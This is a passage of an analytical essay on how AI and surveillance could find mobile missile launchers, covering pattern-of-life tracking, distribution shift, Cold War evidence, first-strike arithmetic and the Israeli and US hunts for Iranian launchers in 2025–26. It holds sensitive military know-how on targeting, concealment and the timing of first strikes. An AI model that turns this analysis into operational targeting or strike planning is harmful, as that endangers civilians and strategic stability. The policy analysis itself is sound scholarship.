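They also cite a US Air Force experiment with a program trained to recognise a missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a nearly vertical view of several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Such overconfidence would make a multiple-hypothesis tracker discard the true explanation early, and the tracker could not recover it when better evidence arrived.

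A defender could cause similar errors deliberately. Small changes to an image designed to fool one neural network often fool others built independently, and researchers have designed such changes without knowing the internal workings of the network they were attacking. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 recently proposed safeguards against this kind of attack. No known attack defeats every safeguard, however, so Fetter and Sankaran don't conclude that the defender always wins. They also suggest that generative AI could help a defender run hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one to counter signals intelligence.

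Fetter and Sankaran see lack of practice as the attacker's main problem. A defender may keep its best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises, so the attacker would first meet them during the strike. In the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers had weeks to adapt the Patriot missile defence system to Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight, and they had to make eleven software changes before it could cope. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable adversary should be able to counter persistent tracking, but they are unsure whether governments will trust concealment enough to forgo building more missiles.

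Software has improved greatly since 2024. Better models should reduce association errors when the sensors record enough detail, but they can't reveal a launcher's moves between satellite passes.

### American moving-target satellites in 2026

The United States is now trying to close some of those gaps. Its military has used moving-target radar since 1991, when it first deployed JSTARS, an aircraft that could image the ground and follow vehicles across a region. As of August 2025, the US Space Force planned to launch its first satellites for tracking moving ground vehicles over the following year (Albon 2025, *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*). It has since set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*.

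Wolfe (2026), in *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*, reported that the nominee to lead the Space Force wanted both moving-target satellites and the ability to disrupt China's military space systems.

The Space Force is also developing satellites to track aircraft. Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years* gives a target of 2028 for the full constellation, and SatNews' *U.S. Space Force Deploys On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (2026) reports that the force was preparing the first launches in September 2026. Success with aircraft would be little evidence that satellites can track trucks, because an airliner's speed changes a radar echo more than 20 times as much as a truck's does, and a truck, unlike an aircraft, can park under trees.

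How well the United States could track launchers depends mainly on how many ground-tracking satellites it puts up, how slow a vehicle they can detect and how long the gaps in coverage last. With only a few satellites, a launcher crew would have plenty of time to move unseen. If the gaps lasted a minute or two, the crew could drive only about a kilometre unseen and would need hiding places very close together. Fetter and Sankaran point out that governments want such satellites mainly to follow tanks and supply convoys in conventional war. Russian and Chinese planners would still have to consider what they could do against their missile launchers.

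## Peacetime habits and wartime dispersal

An attacker that loses a launcher between two satellite passes can find it again sooner if it knows where the crew usually goes. A unit's pattern of life is the regular movements, communications and support activity that let observers recognise it and predict what it will do next. An attacker can learn this pattern over years of peacetime, without the time pressure of the kill chain. But a missile brigade may behave quite differently once war is close.

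### What years of watching can show

Outside analysts have learned a lot from public data alone. A table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 45 Chinese missile brigades, including one at Xiangyang with at least four sites for launch units. The analysts are still unsure which of two missiles the brigade has at Changzhi, where China completed a base in 2022.

In 2024 China test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time in over four decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geolocating China's Unprecedented Missile Launch* describes how analysts used the road markings and vegetation in a picture of a DF-31AG launcher to find the road in satellite images. The road was 1.9 km from their estimated launch area, and both lay inside what seems to be a new military training zone. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a think-tank study that also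 used public data, in this case to examine how China stores, tests, guards and transports warheads from its central store in the Qinling mountains.

A government can add intercepted communications, human agents and far more frequent images.

| What observers record | What it helps them predict |
|---|---|
| Garages and traffic at the gate | How many launchers are at home, and when a unit is about to leave |
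| Exercise areas and launch pads | Where launchers may go in a crisis |
| Roads and bridges the convoys use | Which routes to watch |
| Fuel tankers, field kitchens and guard vehicles | That a launcher is nearby, even if it is under cover |
| Radio schedules and the crews' phones | Which unit is moving, and when it started |

Suppose 100 launchers have 1,000 possible hiding places, and the attacker can watch only 100 places closely. If it chooses those places at random, it can expect to watch ten launchers. If it knows from years of records that the launchers spend 90% of their time in the field at the same 100 places, it can watch those and expect to cover 90 launchers.

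### Bracken's argument from behaviour

Bracken has argued since 2016 that this kind of knowledge makes mobile missiles vulnerable. In his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he wrote that a missile in a silo needs only the order to fire, while a mobile crew also needs instructions on where, when and how to move. Each new location requires spare parts, supplies, technicians and new aiming data for the missile. Bracken expected most of these communications to go by radio, because laying cables in advance would reveal the locations.

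Bracken took his model of the search from business. Uber sends cars to parts of a city that it expects to be busy, and a military could send drones to where launchers are most likely to be. Insurers score each driver by the chance of an accident and the size of the likely payout. A military could score each missile by the chance of finding it in a given spot, the payload it carries and how quickly it can leave. Bracken thought such a system would take years to build.

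Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, called the result "high touch" reconnaissance, meaning frequent, unobtrusive contact with a target through many kinds of sensor. He contrasted it with the Cold War, when satellite passes and agents' reports were infrequent. He did not expect satellites or drones to be enough by themselves. In his account, AI directs the sensors and extracts targets from the data they collect.

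In his September 2026 essay, Bracken describes an everyday version of this. A car insurer's phone app combines records of speed, stops and left turns into what he calls a "behavioral life pattern", which shows, for example, how a customer's driving changes after an hour in a pub.

Similar software might recognise a missile launcher by how its convoy drives, even if radar shows the vehicles only as dots. That would be valuable because behaviour could help distinguish launchers from vehicles that look like them. A crane lorry, for example, probably doesn't travel with a guard force and a fuel tanker. But while an insurer knows whose phone it is tracking, receives data throughout every trip and learns from claims whether its predictions were right, an attacker gets only glimpses of vehicles it may have misidentified and often doesn't find out whether its guesses were correct.

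### The Cold War record

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2014) provides the best historical evidence that such tracking can work. It argues that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better than most scholars believed, then or since.

Their case is strongest for submarines. Using approximate locations from networks of underwater microphones, American submarines found and trailed Soviet missile boats, sometimes for an entire patrol. Trailing was so common that American boats collided with the ones they were following at least three times in 1970 alone. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they were, in port or at sea. Tracking them became harder when longer-range missiles let Soviet boats stay close to home.

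The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, in 1985. In July of that year a US presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets, and the US government set up a Mobile Missile Task Force. The standard was the ability to destroy at least 50–75% of the force, according to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

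Long and Green explain how intercepts could have helped. Satellites that compare a transmitter's signal at several receivers could locate it only to within an area several kilometres across. The content of the messages could reveal a launcher's position far more precisely. If a crew reports that it has reached "Location XYZ", and analysts have already matched that name to a particular field site, they know exactly where the launcher is. A scout vehicle reporting a clear road, or a tanker arranging to meet the launcher, gives away part of the route. Analysts have to read the messages to learn any of this, which usually means breaking a code.

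Much of the evidence that signals intelligence worked against mobile missiles is indirect. Censors removed all the text from the two pages on this effort in the NSA history. A Russian officer, citing the Western press, wrote that intercepts had revealed the positions of the SS-24, which travelled by rail. The historian Matthew Aid says the same of both the SS-24 and the SS-20, a shorter-range truck-mounted missile. Long and Green infer that the same methods would probably have worked against the SS-25. The United States also spent heavily on a stealth drone to watch the launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

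The record therefore supports the claim that patient observation can locate some mobile missiles, but it doesn't show that the United States could have found nearly all of them. The 50–75% standard was a requirement rather than a measured result, and even an attack that met it could have left a quarter or more of the missiles intact.

Long and Green also reject the usual counterexample, the 1991 Gulf War, in which American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. But the United States had not identified the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war, so it had no pattern of life to work from. (Israel prepared for years before it struck Iran's launchers in 2025.) The Iraqi crews also communicated by landline and courier, which left little to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear force would rely on these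 methods, because couriers are slow and an attack on the landlines could cut the crews off from their commanders.

They list tools the United States has gained since 1991. Stealth drones such as the RQ-170 can watch patrol areas in countries with weak air defences, though one crashed in Iran in 2011. Ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks can record passing vehicles, and agents might hide tracking devices on the vehicles. Each tool would help most with slow mapping work, long before anyone decides to strike.

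### When the habits change

A crew that expects an attack has good reason to abandon its peacetime habits. It can stop transmitting, drive at different hours, take a different road and park at a reserve site it has never used.

Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a program learned from and the data it meets in use. If x is what the sensors record and y is the truth about where the launchers are, the program has learned from the joint distribution

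P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

and either factor can change. A change in P(x) means the program sees unfamiliar inputs, such as convoys on forest tracks at night. Its rules may still be right, but it has had little practice in applying them. A change in P(y | x) means that familiar inputs now have a different meaning. Radio silence at a garrison may have meant for years that the launchers were in their garages, and may mean after a dispersal order that they have left. More peacetime data can help with the night convoys. It would only make the program more confident in the outdated rule about silence.

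If half of the 100 launchers go to places they have never used, an attacker still watching the usual 100 places will cover 45 launchers instead of 90. Its software has learned that 90% of launchers are in those places, and will still estimate 90% coverage unless it receives evidence of the change. The recognition programs in the Chinese radar tests also did much worse on unfamiliar terrain, but they learned from appearance, which is harder for a crew to change than its timetable.

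An attacker would want to test its software on a real dispersal, but there have been hardly any. Bracken wrote in 2020 that no country had ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. Exercises are the nearest substitute. Software with a true failure rate of 26% per exercise would still have a 5% chance of tracking every launcher through ten exercises in a row, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. So after ten successes, the attacker couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that its software would fail in one dispersal out of four. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take 299 successes in a row.

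The launchers in an exercise all follow the same orders, so an exercise with 100 launchers is closer to one test than to 100. Developers can use synthetic images to make up for a shortage of launcher pictures, but to simulate a wartime dispersal they would have to know the plan they are trying to discover.

### What a crew cannot change

Peacetime patterns of life can help an observer track missile crews in war even if the crews don't behave identically then. Soldiers tend to do what they have practised, and a force that never rehearses its wartime plan will probably carry it out badly. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *China's Nuclear Inventory* (2020), China's missile units carry out combat-readiness and high-alert duties every month and rotate from standby to ready-to-launch status. An observer may therefore see the early stages of an alert many times a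 year. Kristensen and colleagues think it possible that a few missiles even receive their warheads during exercises.

Launchers' physical needs also persist in wartime. The SS-25 weighs more than 100 tons, and the DF-31A with its launcher weighs about the same, so they can use only certain roads and areas. Long and Green describe an SS-25 unit as a launcher with a mobile command centre, a vehicle carrying supplies and a field kitchen, a massive fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle. Suppose there were 1,000 possible locations, of which launchers had previously used 100. If weak bridges and soft ground ruled out 700 of the other 900, the attacker could cover every remaining possibility by watching 300 places.

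Going silent also restricts a crew's movements, because the crew has to stay near a landline connection or meet couriers at agreed places and times. Commanders could instead authorize the crew to fire without further orders, but Long and Green point out that even governments under severe threat have been reluctant to do that.

A defender can prepare by stocking tunnels with fuel and food and connecting them by buried cable, so that crews can do without tankers and radios for a while. Chinese state media reported in 2018 that the military had built 5,000 km of tunnels, according to ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. The defender could also mislead the attacker about its habits by using one set of sites in every exercise and saving another for war, but its crews would then be less familiar with the wartime sites.

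Peacetime observation is thus likely to be more reliable for showing where launchers can go than for predicting where they will be on a particular night. After a dispersal order, the map of usable roads should still be fairly accurate, but the software's predictions of individual movements may not be.

### Launchers in garages and launchers on alert

An attacker avoids most of these problems if it strikes before the launchers leave their garages. The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) describes how China is thought to raise its alert level only when a crisis emerges. Until then, its launchers are easy to find and usually have no nuclear warheads.

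In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese political scientist and former missile engineer, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how much of China's force would survive a first strike. He applied it to a Soviet attack in 1984 and to American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in every case. *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's summary of his seminar, explains that China has put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival and has relied partly on the nuclear taboo. Wu concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

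CSIS later used Wu's model to calculate the effect of an American strike on China's forces in 2025 and 2035.

| | Peacetime | High alert |
|---|---|---|
| Where the launchers are | At fixed garrisons | At underground forward sites, or on the way there |
| What the attacker has to do | Hit known coordinates | Detect the launchers first |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles that survive | Very few | At most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads, in the 2030s |

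For the high-alert result, CSIS assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that China estimates cautiously how many of its warheads will work. For 2035, it also assumes that every brigade now deployed or in development has its full set of launchers. The chances of detecting a launcher come from Wu's 2020 study.

The number of survivors depends heavily on those detection chances. If China had 110 mobile launchers, an invented figure, 22 survivors would mean the attacker had destroyed 80%. Destroying only 70% would leave 33. Distribution shift could easily cause an error of that size, so 22 is better read as the result of one set of assumptions than as an upper limit on how many launchers China could save.

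The gap between peacetime and high alert depends much less on the exact numbers, because an attacker knows the launchers' coordinates in peacetime but has to search for them on high alert. This is consistent with Li and Wu's argument in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024) that the result of an American first strike depends more on intelligence than on warhead numbers, and would change little if either side's arsenal grew or shrank by half. In 2007 Li had put more weight on the size of the American arsenal.

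Other assessments of China's forces are more favourable. RAND, an American research organisation, judges that China already has a secure second-strike capability, and the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes its forces as becoming more diverse and survivable. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as secure. The surviving warheads in the CSIS calculation would each yield 425 kilotons, and CSIS itself says 30 of them would devastate American cities. Li and Wu estimate that the United States has at most 64 interceptors and would use four against each incoming warhead, so it could engage only 16.

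CSIS also warns against trying to exploit the weakness it describes. If the United States held half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, a strike on China would use up too many of the rest. Conventional cruise missiles could help, but they lack the range to reach silo fields deep inland.

### The best moment to strike

An attacker has the best chance of success in quiet times, when it has the least reason to attack. Let W be the number of warheads that would hit the attacker in a nuclear war if it did not strike first, S the number that would survive its first strike and hit it in return, and q the chance that nuclear war will come anyway. Striking first reduces the expected number of warheads that hit the attacker only if

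S < q × W.

Suppose W is 200 and S is 4 if the launchers are in their garages or 30 if they are on high alert. A strike on the garages passes this test if the chance of war is above 2%, and a strike on the alerted force passes if the chance is above 15%. In a quiet year, a government might put the chance of nuclear war with this adversary well below 1%. In a serious crisis, it might put the chance at 5%, but by then the launchers may have left their garages. The test ignores the people the strike would kill and the possibility that the estimate of S is badly wrong, so a strike that passes could still be a catastrophic choice.

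The most dangerous period is early in a crisis, when the chance of war has risen to 5% and the launchers are still in their garages. Long and Green warn that surveillance that detects the first signs of dispersal would create "dangerous windows of opportunity". AI could make these windows more tempting, because software monitoring every garrison gate and warhead depot would detect preparations sooner, and leaders would know that their information would get much worse once the launchers dispersed.

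If the defender waits to disperse, it may lose its launchers in their garages, but if it disperses early, it may convince the attacker that war is coming. Bracken called full dispersal an extraordinary and dangerous threshold. It can show resolve, as American nuclear alerts did in the Cold War, but it can also provoke the strike it is meant to protect against. He thought that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to recognise this.

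A defender can reduce the danger by keeping some armed launchers in the field at all times. If 33 of 100 launchers are always in the field, even a perfect strike on the garrisons misses those 33. To do this, China would have to move nuclear warheads around the country in peacetime and give up some of the political control its leaders have valued. These deployments would also give an attacker years of data on how the launchers operate away from their garrisons.

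## Hunting mobile launchers from Kosovo to Iran

An attacker that doesn't hit launchers in their garages has to hunt them in the field. Armed forces have tried this several times since 1991, always against missiles with conventional warheads. A launcher in the field is a time-sensitive target, meaning one that must be struck quickly because it is dangerous or will soon be gone. Planners can assign most targets, such as bridges and factories, to particular aircraft a day or more ahead, but to strike a launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel, they have to divert an aircraft already in flight or keep one waiting nearby.

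Reported times for such strikes are hard to compare because they start and stop at different points.

| Hunt or trial | Reported time | What the time covers | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 10 minutes | How long a crew stayed at its site after firing | Locating the launcher |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Often hours | First sighting to strike | Getting the position to a pilot |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Minutes to hours | First sighting to approval | Approval |
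| Baghdad, 2003 | About 45 minutes | Informant's tip to bombs | Knowing who was in the building |
| US Army trial, 2020 | 20 seconds, down from 20 minutes | Sensor data to firing order | The search, which the trial didn't time |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | "Within minutes" | A launcher's emergence to the strike | Seeing it before it fired or hid |

### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud missiles during the Gulf War, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Its crews hid their launchers under bridges by day and fired at night. As Ynet recounts, American and British forces repeatedly failed to find the launchers, even with special forces on the ground.

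The 1,500 American sorties that ended without a confirmed kill mostly failed at the fix step. Satellites detected the heat of the launches, and fighters were already circling over the western desert, but a launcher crew could be gone within about ten minutes. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, counted 42 sightings by aircrews overhead. They could locate the launcher well enough to drop bombs in only eight of those cases, so faster approval would not have helped in the other 34.

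Iraqi missile fire fell after the first week, then rose again near the end of the war. The crews apparently fired less often because aircraft were overhead, although none had demonstrably hit a mobile launcher. A fall in fire is therefore weak evidence that launchers have been destroyed, including in Iran.

Stanley (2006), in *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, describes how the Pentagon responded by spending billions of dollars on precision weapons, better surveillance, and reconnaissance aircraft that could stay overhead longer. Stanley, an Air Force major who had served on missile crews, thought the equipment had improved faster than the organisation. He wanted a permanent team for hunting launchers, with intelligence staff, its own school and regular exercises.

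### Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces for 78 days. Its hardest mobile targets were air-defence launchers, which switched off their radars and moved often. Benjamin Lambeth of RAND later found that NATO had confirmed destroying only three of about 25 batteries of the SA-6, a truck-sized tracked missile system.

By the Kosovo war, the United States had Predator drones, which sent live video to headquarters. Pilots in the air couldn't see the video, so somebody watching it had to guide them to the target by radio, roof by roof. The Air Force fitted a Predator with a laser to mark targets directly, but the modified drone arrived too late in the war to matter much.

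In Afghanistan in 2001 the Predator carried its own missiles, so the aircraft that found a target could also attack it. This removed the delay of handing the target over to a pilot, but deciding whether to fire still took time. On the first night of the war, a Predator followed a convoy thought to include the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. He escaped while American commanders debated whether and where to fire.

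The best-known fast strike of the 2003 Iraq war took place in Baghdad on 7 April. An informant reported that Saddam Hussein was in a building there, and a B-1 bomber already in the air hit it about 45 minutes later. The crew took roughly 12 of those minutes to act on the coordinates. The strike was fast, but Hussein survived, so the report was wrong or out of date.

None of this showed that the United States could now find missile launchers. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the Oslo Nuclear Project, wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the search for launchers in 2003 produced limited results, as it had in 1991.

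### Software between the sensor and the weapon

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to develop software that finds objects in drone video. It grew into a system that shows detections from many sources on one map and helps officers match them with weapons. One American officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without. That cuts the time per approval from two minutes to 45 seconds, but these figures exclude the time needed to find the target.

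Maven was weaker at recognition. According to the same Bloomberg report, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. These figures are more than two years old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

The US Army tried to shorten the next part of the kill chain in Project Convergence, a 2020 exercise in the Arizona desert. Software took data from satellites and drones, chose a weapon and sent it the coordinates. Army officials said this cut the time from sensor to firing order from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That saving is slightly larger than the 18 minutes that AI saved in the worked time budget. But the Army was shooting at targets on its own test range, and the times did not include finding the targets or the flight of the shell.

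DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes growing American spending on secret research into using AI to predict launches of nuclear-capable missiles and to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that one project had a proposed budget of $83 million. No results are public, so it is impossible to say whether the software works.

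### June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and fought for twelve days. *Operation Rising Lion* (Wald, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the hunt for Iran's launchers. It is a report for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington group that favours close military ties with Israel, and relies heavily on Israeli officials.

Israel had reportedly planned the operation for almost two decades, refined it intensively for nine months, and studied Iran's air defences, command structure and commanders' daily habits. *How Iran's air defense systems were defeated so quickly* (Gunn, 2025) describes how agents smuggled drones, explosives and Spike anti-tank missiles into Iran months in advance, then used them against air defences from inside the country before the first jets crossed the border.

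The opening attack also killed the commanders of Iran's missile force. Iran had planned to reply with as many as 1,000 ballistic missiles, but it fired none for at least 16 hours and then only about 200. Two members of the Revolutionary Guards told the New York Times that strikes on the bases had made it impossible to move missiles quickly from storage to launch pads, according to *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (Parry, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025).

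Iran keeps most of its missiles and launchers in what it calls missile cities, networks of tunnels under mountains. Israel had no weapon that could destroy the tunnels, but a launcher can't fire from inside one. According to Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025), Israeli strikes on the entrances disabled the bases at Tabriz, Kermanshah and Imam Ali on the first day, and the missiles inside them played no part in the rest of the war. Aircraft returned every 12 hours to keep trapped launchers from getting out. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* records that they also attacked the digging equipment.

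Drones hunted the launchers that did come out. Each drone could circle for up to 15 hours, and some struck launchers shortly before they were due to fire. Many Iranian missiles use liquid fuel, which crews had to load at the launch site, keeping the launchers in the open for longer. Iran had disguised many of the trucks as civilian vehicles, but this did little to protect a truck if drone operators had seen it leave a missile base. Israel lost ten drones, eight of them to Iranian missiles.

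Four days into the war, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of the force. According to Wald and colleagues, Israel had put 293 of 480 launchers out of action by the end of the war, and drones hit 200 of those. Israel destroyed 198 and shut the other 95 inside tunnels, so almost a third of the 293 could return to use once crews cleared the rubble.

The hunt worked best in western Iran. As the war went on, Iran fired more from bases around Isfahan and Shiraz, farther from Israel, where Israeli drones and jets had less time to search.

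### February to April 2026

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026 and ended with a ceasefire on 8 April. This time the United States took part from the start, and the two air forces searched the whole country for about 470 launchers. Iran had also prepared, and it launched missiles within hours.

JNS's *Inside the Israeli Air Force's hunt for Iran's launchers* includes a rare first-hand account from an Israeli reserve major, identified as A., who piloted an armed Hermes drone from a trailer in Israel. The drone reached a launch site in central Iran three hours after the war began, and he saw two missiles already upright on their launchers, able to fire within seconds.

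A second drone attacked and missed, and then A. fired and hit. They turned to another launcher, where the other drone missed, A. missed, and A. hit on a second run. The two crews needed five shots to hit two launchers that were standing still in plain view. A. blamed the misses on flying at the limits of what the aircraft and its weapons could do. If each shot had a 40% chance of hitting, three shots would hit a launcher 78% of the time, provided the launcher didn't fire first. The crews could see each miss at once and try again, which helped.

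Launcher crews did as much as they could underground. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), a Financial Times report, describes a checklist that takes an hour or more, in which the crew loads the missile and enters its flight data inside the tunnel. At a launch site it has prepared and practised on, the crew can then set up and fire in about ten minutes. On an unprepared roadside, levelling the truck and recalculating can add as much as 30 minutes. After launch, the heat of the exhaust reveals the crew's position, and the crew has to pack up and hide a vehicle up to 20 metres long.

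The Israeli air force used drones to watch likely launch sites for hours and attack anything that emerged. Fighter jets, which carry heavier bombs but can't stay as long, hit tunnels, factories, headquarters and fuel depots. Intelligence officers drew up new strike plans every day from signs as simple as which bases were firing. They assumed a site was probably blocked if it had been silent for several days, and sent aircraft to any that had fired for three days in a row.

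Closing some entrances also made the others easier to watch. Analysts told the Financial Times that the attackers seemed to be leaving a few open to funnel the crews into places that drones were already watching. Sam Lair, a missile researcher, explained in FPRI's *Understanding the Third Gulf War* (2026) that drones could follow the launchers as they came out and strike them or pass their positions to longer-range weapons. American MQ-9 Reaper drones could mark targets with a laser for other aircraft. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) examined more than 35 American strike videos and found evidence of such marking in strikes on air defences, including some mobile ones. Some videos suggest that drones also directed missiles fired from the ground, but this is uncertain.

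By Israel's account, the hunt made most of its progress early. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Israel claimed to have destroyed 60% of the launchers in the first week and about two-thirds by 12 March. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives the Israeli figure for day 16 as 70% disabled. By day 24, the Israeli figure was about 335 launchers, still roughly 70%. However, a CIA analysis in May concluded that Iran still had about 75% of its pre-war launchers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

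Even by Israeli figures, eight more days of searching barely changed the total. Iranian teams were reopening tunnels, and crews had dispersed some launchers to barns, thickets and bridges. Trucks bringing new missiles revealed some of these hiding places. A. said the Iranians had become harder to catch than in 2025 because they launched faster.

### What AI did over Iran

There is little public evidence that AI found launchers in either campaign. The most specific claim is in a trade-press article, Egozi's *AI-Powered Hermes 900 Hunts Iranian Missile Launchers In 24/7 U.S.-Israeli Operation*, which reports that Hermes 900 crews used AI over suspected launch areas to analyse data as it came in and detect targets automatically. Even if true, this doesn't establish how many launchers the software found or how many harmless trucks it flagged. USI of India's *Joint Air Campaigns* also mentions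 "AI assistance" in an opening strike of 2026, but that strike was mainly against air defences.

A. credited the intelligence staff who chose where his drone should look. He didn't mention AI, though a serving officer might not be free to discuss it. Both militaries have AI tools and very likely used them to sort the video and intercepts from so large a campaign.

The hunt may not have needed very good recognition software, because the drones were watching tunnel entrances. If one in five heavy vehicles leaving a missile base is a launcher, 96% of the alarms from the detector in the million-truck example would be real, compared with fewer than 1% in that example. A person watching the video could do nearly as well. Success at a tunnel entrance is therefore little evidence that software could pick out launchers across a whole country.

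### Why Iranian fire fell

Both governments cited the drop in Iranian missile fire as proof that the hunt was working. JINSA (2026) counted the ballistic missiles fired on each of the first five days of both wars.

| Day | 2025, at Israel | 2026, at Israel | 2026, at all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 73 | 428 |
| 2 | 200 | 57 | 170 |
| 3 | 105 | 28 | 186 |
| 4 | 68 | 20 | 108 |
| 5 | 37 | 9 | 42 |

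On 10 March 2026, the eleventh day of the war, Iran fired 27 missiles, 94% fewer than on the first day, according to JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026). It fired 46 the next day, according to the following update, and 32 the day after that.

At least three things could have caused the fall. The attackers may have destroyed the launchers. They may have suppressed them, leaving intact launchers trapped behind blocked entrances or crews afraid to come out. Or Iran may have fired less to save missiles and launchers for later.

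Some arithmetic shows how much destruction alone could explain. If N is the number of launchers that still exist and r is the number of missiles each one fires in a day, then

daily fire = N × r.

Iran's missile fire fell by a factor of about 16 between the first day and the eleventh. If two-thirds of the launchers were gone by then, as Israel claimed, the rest would have fired 143 missiles a day at the first day's rate, but Iran fired 27. Each surviving launcher was therefore firing about a fifth as often as before. This estimate treats all launchers alike, although those that fire short-range missiles at the Gulf states can't reach Israel. The first day may also have been unusual, because crews had launchers loaded and ready. Still, destruction on the scale Israel claimed would explain only part of the fall.

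JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* argues that a shortage of launchers was the main cause. Every launch exposes a launcher to attack, so each barrage leaves fewer for the next. This reasoning had worked well in 2025. On 16 June, JINSA forecast that Iran would fire more than 20 missiles on only two to five of the remaining days, and JINSA's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025) later counted five such days.

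It worked badly in 2026. After the first five days, JINSA thought Iran might lose the ability to fire medium-range missiles at Israel within about a week. But JNS reports that Iran had fired about 500 ballistic missiles at Israel by 24 March. JINSA counted 187 in the first five days, which leaves more than 300 over the next 20, or about 15 a day, compared with nine on day five. The two counts may not match exactly, but Iran's daily rate should not have risen if it was simply running out of launchers.

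Suppression explains some of this. The 95 launchers trapped in 2025 could not fire, although Israel had not destroyed them. An Israeli security source told CTech that the noise of drones alone had deterred crews from preparing launches that year. In 2026 Israeli intelligence reported low morale, absenteeism and burnout among the missile units, according to ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026). Israel had an interest in publicising this, but A. also described keeping launchers in their tunnels as the drones' first aim. After the ceasefire, the US defence secretary acknowledged that Iran was "digging out" missiles and launchers, according to The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026). At least some of the shortfall in fire was therefore due to launchers that were buried but recoverable.

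There is also evidence that Iran was hoarding missiles. *Iran remains a stubborn foe after absorbing massive US-Israeli attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites data from the conflict-tracking group ACLED showing that Iranian strikes of all kinds averaged about 30 a day for three weeks in March. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center said this made her wonder whether the fall reflected "a capacity issue or a strategy issue". Attacks on the United Arab Emirates then rose in the last ten days before the ceasefire. A steady rate followed by an increase is what one would expect if Iran was rationing its missiles, though crews reopening tunnels about as fast as aircraft closed them could also have produced it.

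Iran can launch drones without the scarce missile trucks, so drone attacks offer a partial check on whether lost launchers explain the fall in missile attacks. By 4 March Iranian drone attacks had fallen 73% and missile attacks 86%, according to General Dan Caine, the top US military officer. The similar drops suggest that lost launchers were not the only cause. CSIS's explanations include the strikes themselves, broken communications after the deaths of Iranian leaders, and more deliberate use of remaining stocks. In June 2025 Israel had blamed smaller barrages on poor coordination and explicitly rejected hoarding as the reason, according to ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025).

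Destruction and suppression best fit the first five days of the 2026 campaign, when the attackers were hitting launchers fastest and closing the tunnels. Suppression and hoarding better fit the plateau that followed, because the number of launchers out of action had nearly stopped rising. Firing data can't distinguish suppression from hoarding, because a launcher fires nothing whether it is waiting for orders or trapped in a blocked tunnel.

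### What improved after 1991, and why it worked

Hoffmann called June 2025 arguably the first time an air campaign had successfully attacked mobile launchers on a large scale, and thought 2026 was repeating that success. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous secretaryrofdefenserock, groups the Iranian campaigns with past failures and cites the CIA's estimate of what survived. Hoffmann has the better case on whether aircraft can now hit launchers. No kills were confirmed in 1991, whereas in 2026 the two governments published dozens of videos of kills. But Iran was still firing when the ceasefire began, after almost six weeks.

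The largest technical improvement was the armed drone, which avoids most of the delays in the time budget and lets its operators see whether a shot has missed. It also solves much of the problem pilots had in 1991, when they often saw the flash of a launch but couldn't find the truck.

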